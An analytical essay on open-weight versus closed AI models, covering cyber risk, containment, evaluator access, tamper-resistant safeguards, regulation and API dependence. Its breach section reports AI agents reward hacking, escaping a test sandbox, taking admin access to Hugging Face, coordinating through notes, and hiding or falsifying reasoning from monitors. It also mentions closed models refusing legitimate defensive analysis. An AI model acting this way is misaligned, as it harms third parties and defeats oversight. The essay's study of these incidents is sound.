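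Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can use AI to watch a whole network for intruders, which has always been short-staffed work. But software updates can't stop people from being deceived, so fraud and phishing may get worse even if software improves. Criminals already use AI to translate and polish their messages, although Saxe thinks this has added little damage so far, since plenty of people clicked on the badly written ones. In biology, a five-month head start would help defenders much less than it helps a browser maker, because five months would not have been enough to test and manufacture the Covid-19 vaccines.

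## Safety problems inside closed development

A provider's filters, account checks and logs protect a closed model from misuse by customers. They don't cover the developer's own laboratory, where researchers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Private weights make AI safer only if the developer can control the model during training and testing, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

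### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. Both ran as agents that could run programs and work unsupervised for long periods. Their environment was designed to keep them off the internet.

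According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, agents got out starting on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, might hold the answers to their tasks. They found its users' login credentials exposed on the internet and combined them with flaws in the site's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server process to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The prototype did most of this.

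Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which would have made the agents more likely to try it again.

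OpenAI had warnings before the escape. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the same internal server, and a team at the company noticed some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the server crashed, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company blocked the routes they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the escape.

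OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, made its detection of the intrusion sound better than it was. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already caught and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's August report dates its own alert to 19 July, when agents in later tests attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. The company connected the two cases the next day.

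### What private weights did and didn't prevent

The prototype broke into another company even though nobody outside OpenAI had its weights. But open developers also train and test their models privately before releasing them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and an agent could escape from their labs in the same way. The breach is a reason to distrust containment at both open and closed developers.

Private weights did help OpenAI respond. By the end of July it had shut down the prototype and closely related models and moved the files to restricted storage. If the weights had been public, other people could have kept running the model.

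OpenAI also points out that its commercial products have protections the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from these products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. If that figure is roughly right, customers using a closed model through an API are much safer than the July breach suggests. The figure is less reassuring about research, because a developer must turn off some of these protections to measure a model's full abilities.

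The clean-up supports the case for open weights more directly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused to do much of Hugging Face's analysis, which involved real attack code. The company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

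Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, but adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed providers can also make exceptions for defenders they trust. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach, although a company under attack may not have time to apply.

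### Models that outsiders cannot test

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard OpenAI looked for cases and which ones it chose to publish, and a company that published none could still have had more.

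Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

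These sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims about control. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable, since a mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Developers often watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In the July tests, OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit in this reasoning when they planned to deceive the software grading them. The most worrying claim, from Mills's sources, is that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a false version for the monitors. If so, one of the main ways of catching a misbehaving agent is becoming less reliable, and only a few companies can study the models involved.

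Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders can examine a model directly if someone sells or publishes it. SaferAI and Far.ai tested the safeguards of closed models by sending them requests, and anyone with an open model's weights can study it much more thoroughly. For an internal model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own reports, employees who talk to journalists, evaluators whom the developer lets in, or a victim such as Hugging Face.

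### What researchers need weights for

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. She can ask it, but the answer may be wrong. If she has the weights, she can record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a request) and look for a pattern that appears in tests but not in ordinary use. She can then alter that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently.

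She can also test how training changes a model. AISI's finding that minutes of retraining can defeat tamper-resistant safeguards came from this kind of experiment. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, but they decide what training to allow, and few would let a stranger train a model to be harmful.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with closed models.

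Providers can change a model that developers use through an API. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Providers also retire old models, so nobody can now repeat the experiments on either of those versions of GPT-3.5. A downloaded copy of an open model avoids both problems.

Closed products may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the model, and a researcher who sees only the final answer can't tell which part produced it. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given. The difference matters a lot to anyone assessing how dangerous the model would be if its weights leaked.

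Most closed products return only text. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident the model is, and most methods of estimating this use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Asking the model to state its confidence is not a substitute, because its stated confidence may not match those probabilities. Some APIs supply probabilities for the text they return, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that supplies them for whatever text a researcher chooses, or that provides internal activations.

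The table summarises what they think each kind of model can support.

| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an AI system can do a task at all | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that people can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the provider also separates the model from the added parts | Enough |
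| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the provider also releases more information | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal activity | Not enough | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues concede that a single example of harmful behaviour in a closed model is worth reporting even if nobody can explain it, and that researchers who study how AI affects the public should generally test the products the public uses. Weights also don't reveal what a model was trained on, so when a model scores well on a test, a researcher who has only the weights can't tell whether the test questions were in its training data. Checking this requires a fully open model such as OLMo.

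The advice that researchers use an open-weight model whenever possible is good for questions about language models in general, but someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's strongest model deceives its monitors has to study that model. An experiment on an open model can't settle the question, though it might give a useful hint, since the best open models are only months behind the public frontier.

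A closed developer could solve many of these problems without publishing anything. It could promise to keep old versions available, let researchers use the model without its filters, and record activations for them on its own servers. Academic services in the United States and Europe already record activations for researchers using open-weight models, which shows that researchers don't always need their own copy of the weights.

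### Letting evaluators in

Closed laboratories can also invite outsiders to examine models that aren't on sale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents working inside these companies, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. About two months after the pilot ended, OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes, which illustrates how occasional visits can miss problems that arise later.

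The Decoder reports that after the breach, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had earlier estimated the death toll from open release, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from a few exceptions they marked. But they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they had less to say about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

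METR's work at Anthropic was much more extensive. It lasted eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

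METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analysed the scores. METR's guess that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up is even more tentative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

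METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information but couldn't stop METR from telling readers that it had done so.

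Even so, METR found a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company admitted in a private version that METR read that the speed-up might already be more than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

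Publishing the weights of Anthropic's released models would not have uncovered this, because the evidence was in internal documents and unreleased models. Evaluators with good access are more useful than open weights for finding problems inside a laboratory. But the company decides whether to let them in and how much they may publish, whereas anyone can study published weights without permission.

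### Whether self-improving AI matters more than open weights

Some people who fear advanced AI think the argument over open weights is a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. On this view, the immediate need is to stop frontier development, which governments can do without banning open-weight models.

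According to the post, today's open models don't pose this danger because they aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work independently for long enough, and because smaller laboratories lack the enormous computing power that the research requires. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but this doesn't make the point about computing power less plausible.

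The closed laboratories say openly that they want to automate their research. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years, with people mainly reading its reports. Coming after the July breach, this plan would mean less supervision of more capable agents.

Nathan Lambert (2026) is more sceptical in *Where I stand on RSI*. He accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work at these companies, but thinks the anxious, competitive culture around them exaggerates the risks. He recalls that the main dangers people predicted in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. This is a fair reason to discount the mood Mills describes, but not METR's measurements or the breach.

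The claim that open weights are secondary is persuasive for now but may not stay true for long. Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%. If AI caused 80% of a doubling at Anthropic, it made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast, which is already past that point. The two measures aren't quite the same, and METR's figures are rough. But if open developers stay within a year of Anthropic's internal models, somebody could soon publish a model that speeds up AI research considerably. Only organisations with a lot of computing power could make full use of it, but several governments and companies have that.

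### Whether open competition speeds up the race

Open weights might also make the race among closed laboratories more dangerous. A 2024 LessWrong post, *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, asks about this familiar claim, but there is little evidence for it.

Published models could increase competition between developers in two ways. A rival can use a published model as a research assistant, study its design and train on its outputs without the developer noticing. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid giving competitors a much smaller advantage than this. Free models also put pressure on leading companies, which have to keep building better products to justify their prices when free equivalents of their best ones appear within months.

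Competition could also slow the race if free models took so much revenue that closed laboratories couldn't afford to train the next generation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this is unlikely, because free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers pay for frontier abilities. The paper makes this point in defence of open weights, but the point also supports the racing argument, because leading laboratories would have both the money and a reason to hurry if their revenue continued and their lead lasted only a few months.

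Secrecy may also speed up the race. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that the gap between internal and public models intensifies competition unnecessarily, and proposes limiting laboratories to publicly released models in their own AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises a similar proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei wants developers to wait, perhaps for 60 days, before using a new model to train its successor, and Patel would start that wait only when the public can use the model. He reasons that if a company can't trust its safeguards against ordinary misuse, it certainly shouldn't let the model build a more powerful one.

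Patel's rule runs into a problem when a model is dangerous to release widely for reasons that have little to do with AI research. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, and the rule would have pressed the company to either release it widely or leave it out of its research. But the rule wouldn't require developers to publish weights. They could comply by selling access through an API, which would let outsiders test the model while the developer kept the power to withdraw it.

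## Ways to make open release safer

A middle position between publishing every model and publishing none is that developers should test each model first and publish its weights only if the added risk looks acceptable. Amodei and many supporters of open models hold versions of this view. It can work only if developers have safeguards that still function after other people have the weights, and if somebody can stop a release when the tests go badly.

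### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning dangerous information, while most safeguards teach it not to use what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The filter used a quick search for suspicious terms to pick out documents, then a slower AI classifier to judge them.

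O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Filtering also takes little computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount in this experiment at less than 1% of that used for training, although the filter removed many harmless documents. If a filter fails, a developer may not notice until the end of a long training run and then have to start again, which could take far more computing power than the filtering itself.

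It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps gives. Casper and colleagues note that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text may be harder, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is. Someone who can assemble a large, accurate library on biological weapons probably needs less help from a model than a novice does. The models tested were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and larger models may need more thorough filtering if they learn more from each document the filter misses.

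An attacker can give the model the missing information instead of retraining it. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer, and AI agents can now search for such papers. A model without knowledge of a field might search badly, as people without that knowledge do, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

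Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of science. It does much less to prevent simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text, and it has failed on some very narrow scientific topics. Results vary even within biology, where OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

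Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026, and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

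This fits the expectation that hacking would be harder to filter out than biology. Moonshot could perhaps have filtered more aggressively, but that might also have made the model worse at repairing software, which is a large part of what its customers want.

### Making a finished model hard to change

A developer can also try to build resistance into a model it has already trained. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning achieves less. Another, called unlearning, trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Some researchers instead teach the model false facts about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work.

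The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

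Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as ten examples restored knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost, even though the examples were unrelated to that knowledge. Since unrelated text could bring it back, the model had probably kept the knowledge and only stopped displaying it. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken trained refusals. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could unintentionally make it less safe, and would need to test it again before giving it to staff.

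AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims for the benefits of filtering without discarding the knowledge. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate part of the weights. The developer can then leave that part out of the public release and keep it for vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

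Even if modular training works in large models, users could supply the missing information in a prompt or train it back in. The developer would also have to decide what knowledge to withhold, which is much easier for virology than for hacking. And the withheld part of the model would be an obvious target for thieves.

### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. They also read the documentation for widely downloaded models that ten organisations released in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model, gpt-oss, with harmful fine-tuning before release.

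Casper and colleagues stress that developers may do safety work without reporting it, and the survey stops in October 2025. But a hospital or government choosing a model can't rely on unreported work. Companies have little commercial reason to do this research, because a good safeguard costs them money and mostly protects strangers, and enough retraining will eventually remove any safeguard. Their weak incentive is a good argument for funding the research publicly.

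Investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used, and better tracing would help. A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights, and researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone which model a modified copy came from. But common changes such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization can erase many watermarks, and investigators need the attacker's copy to examine its weights.

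### Setting the threshold

Safeguards on open models are weak, so safety depends mostly on the decision whether to release them. A framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases the model in stages, or limits access to vetted users while it decides about the weights |
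| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones release |

Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because providers of closed models can still block an attack with filters and account checks. They also want developers to test a model after harmful fine-tuning and after other changes, because a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another.

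The threshold also depends on how people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable after DNA suppliers improve their screening. This is sensible, but the framework has no formula for combining these considerations, so developers must make an overall judgement. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This could happen even if both companies judged honestly, and a developer that badly wants to publish can usually find a reason to call its model green.

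Outside audits with full access to the weights would make such judgements more trustworthy. Developers can also learn more by widening access gradually, starting with selected testers, then offering an API, and publishing the weights last. They could also let users run most of the model on their own machines while keeping a few layers on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, but it would give the developer some control while it watches for problems.

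### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers need to test a model again after changing how they train it, even if the base model stays the same. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai reports in its model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training.

Z.ai announced the two-week delay on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company promised further safety work, early access for selected partners, and a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

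Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well Z.ai did.

Z.ai kept to the order it had announced. It says that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and the API followed, and the weights came last. Blanco dates the publication of the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay, under the standard MIT licence. The full model's licence is nearly the same, but it adds a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars and seems aimed at very large companies rather than at criminals.

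There is little evidence that the delay changed the model itself. The model card published with the weights lists a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. That score and the one on ExploitBench match those Z.ai announced on 14 August. If Z.ai had weakened the model's hacking ability before release, new tests should have produced lower scores, though the card may just repeat the old ones. The card has no results from the safety assessment. In September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in most attempts.

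The trusted-access programme could not limit who used the model after its release either. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the released model. Hugging Face later showed more than 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, but they can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

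The delay gave selected defenders some time and set a precedent, but it was short even by the standards of ordinary releases. If Blanco's date is right, the weights came out eleven days after the announcement. Moonshot had planned the same gap for Kimi K3 a month earlier, apparently without presenting it as a safety measure.

A more serious weakness is that Z.ai announced a release date before it had finished its tests. A release is conditional on testing only if a bad result would stop it, and the announcement, as Reuters and Axios reported it, did not specify any result that would have led the company to withhold the weights.

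Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code in any ExploitBench task. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same test, so Kimi K3's failure is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3.

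### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already bases some of its rules on risk. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical details public, is exempt from some of the paperwork that closed developers owe regulators and business customers. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

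The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the largest open models are likely to exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on these duties if it substantially changes the model's capabilities or risks.

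Some of these duties fit open models badly. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense before publication but not after. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but for open weights this would end official downloads and would not remove existing copies. The code acknowledges that developers can't monitor released weights properly and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release.

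The Act therefore requires a developer to examine a powerful open model, but sets no test result that would oblige it to keep the weights private. This makes careless publication harder, but a developer could still test a model thoroughly, find it dangerous and argue that it had reduced the risk enough to publish the weights.

### The American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

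Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. This suits open weights, since nobody can recall them later, but a lot would depend on a single decision.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could examine a model before its developer had set a release date. Only partners chosen by Z.ai could do that with GLM-5.3. The liability rule would be harder on open developers if the final text covered modified copies, because they might have to pay for the actions of a model somebody else had retrained.

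Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block a model.

### Bans and export controls

American officials reportedly considered a ban on Chinese models in July, but as Amodei pointed out, it would have bound businesses rather than criminals. A narrower restriction could guard against hidden triggers in models. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model behave badly when given a particular prompt. A power company can't easily rule out such a trigger in a model whose training it didn't see, so it has reason to be careful about using any such model, including an American one, in systems that control the grid. This risk supports rules for critical infrastructure, but not a ban on a bookshop using Kimi K3 to answer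 its customers.

Export controls work on things that a government can stop at a border, such as chips, or that a company can switch off, such as Claude Fable 5 in June. They are much less useful for open weights, because American export rules generally don't cover published technology and software, and a government can't stop a file at the border once anyone can download it. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote controls for the weights of the most powerful models but exempted open models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

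The government could keep an American model's weights in the country only by stopping its developer from publishing them at all. That would require a much broader power than controlling exports and would probably face a free-speech challenge. It still wouldn't affect weights published in China. Chip controls do affect Chinese developers indirectly, though they probably hinder new base models more than the kind of further training that produced GLM-5.3.

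### China's balance of openness and control

The strongest open models come mostly from China, so Chinese rules matter more to open release than American ones do. China regulates some aspects of AI heavily. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the measures dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models. The measures also govern services offered to the public inside China, so a company could follow all of them on its Chinese website and still publish a model abroad that is very good at hacking.

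This has started to change, so far mostly through guidance. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants open-source developers and communities to tell users about risks, define prohibited uses and make clear who is responsible for security. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai also sets red lines at which a developer should suspend release. It leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Neither document forces a developer to keep a model private.

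Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons to keep releasing open-weight models, but their government could quickly order them to stop if it decided that the best models were too dangerous or too valuable to give away. An order to just a few companies would end most new releases of the strongest open-weight models. Plans that depend on a steady supply of these models therefore depend partly on Chinese policy.

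### Testing models from other countries

The most obvious objection to mandatory testing is that one country's testing rules don't bind another country's laboratories. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, also about three weeks after the model's release. Such tests help defenders understand what they face, but they come too late to inform the developer's decision to release the weights.

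Foreign testers can examine a model before its weights are released if the developer sells API access first. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They had no power to stop the release, but if they had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had to ignore a public warning to go ahead. A month between API access and the release of the weights would give testers in several countries time to examine a model and compare results, and would be a modest thing for governments to ask of one another.

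Governments also have some influence over foreign developers through their own markets. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. An American law could require hosting sites and cloud companies to check that a very capable model had passed certain tests before offering it. Most businesses would then avoid an untested model, so its developer would lose customers, but determined attackers would still get the file somewhere else. These measures discourage reckless release, but only the developer's own government can reliably prevent it.

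An international agreement would need a way to check that developers were complying. In principle, a laboratory could use cryptography to prove that it had left certain material out of its training data without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say this would take far too much computing power for a model of today's size. For now, inspectors would need access to the laboratory or to the weights before release.

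### Whether testing favours large closed companies

The tests are probably affordable for the models that matter most, though the other common objection is that only rich companies can pay for them. A developer that can afford to train a leading model can also afford to filter its data and attack an altered copy, and public institutes already test some models at their own expense. Under the approach that Tse and colleagues propose, a university or start-up with a much weaker model needs only light checks, and a law could exempt it altogether.

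A delay may hurt an open developer more than the expense of testing. Kimi K3 was the best open model at hacking for only about a month before GLM-5.3 overtook it. If Moonshot had waited two months to publish K3, it would have been second-best at release. A rule that delayed every open developer equally would not change their order, but one that delayed only American developers would make them lose customers to Chinese rivals.

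Lower thresholds for open models also favour closed companies directly. A regulator might block an open model but allow the sale of an equally capable closed one. The difference in risk can justify this, but only if the closed model's safeguards work. Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that some don't. Regulators should attack a closed model's safeguards as hard as they attack an open model's weights. If simple prompts defeat the safeguards, they should apply the lower threshold to the closed model too.

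## How API-only access makes developers dependent

The controls that let a provider block criminals also give it power over paying customers. A software firm that sells insurers a letter-drafting tool, for example, owns its program, brand and contracts, but the provider owns the model that writes the letters. The provider can withdraw the model, raise its price, limit the number of requests, forbid certain uses, change the model's behaviour or retire the version the firm relies on, all without the firm's consent.

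### Access, price and rate limits

Losing access does the most damage because the tool stops working at once. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, either side can end the contract without giving a reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic can suspend a customer much faster if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules, the law forbids the service, or continuing would cost it materially more. Misuse by one clerk at an insurer could be enough for Anthropic to suspend the whole firm.

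A firm that loses API access could recover very little of its losses afterwards. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. For most other claims, it caps damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the cost of finding a substitute. OpenAI has a similar cap, but under the May 2025 version of its agreement, it could generally end a contract early only if the customer broke it and failed to fix the breach within 30 days. A firm can protect itself by keeping a tested connection to a second provider or, if it is a large enough customer, by negotiating a longer notice period.

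Providers can raise their published prices at two to four weeks' notice. If the firm has sold insurers a year's service at a fixed price, it has to absorb the increase. It can shorten its prompts, send easy letters to a cheaper model or negotiate a fixed rate. But the firm's bill can rise even if the list price doesn't. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that Claude Sonnet 5 had nominally the same introductory price as the previous Sonnet, but that an independent expert found it generated considerably more tokens for the same prompt, which could make it 30% more expensive for many uses.

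A rate limit caps how much an account can send to the model in a given period. After a big storm, insurers may need ten times as many letters as usual, and a firm that hits its limit can't write them all. It can ask for a higher limit, make some of its customers wait or send the overflow to another model, but OpenAI forbids its own customers from setting up their systems to avoid its limits.

When service slows, customers can't easily tell whether the provider is short of capacity or is favouring someone else. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite a US Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for its best chips so that it could serve a model provider it had partnered with. They worry that model providers could quietly slow down their own competitors in the same way.

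### Permitted uses, behaviour and retirement

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit using the API in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in apps that people under 18 are likely to use. A developer therefore can't build a diagnosis assistant or a children's homework helper on it. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 block penetration testing, in which a security company attacks a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weak points. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday work for security professionals, but expects to keep blocking it until it can better verify who is asking. A developer in a blocked field has to use another model or persuade the provider to make an exception.

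The rules can also change after a developer has built its product. Anthropic can update its terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. An earlier version of those terms banned competing products but not the resale of access, and the current version bans both. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, override a customer's own agreement wherever the two conflict, so a lawyer who rereads only the signed contract could miss an important change.

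Sometimes a provider changes the model while the customer's code stays the same. Researchers measured such shifts in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of prime numbers. A similar shift could make an insurer's tool start refusing to write letters that deny claims. The insurer can request a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and run its own tests every day.

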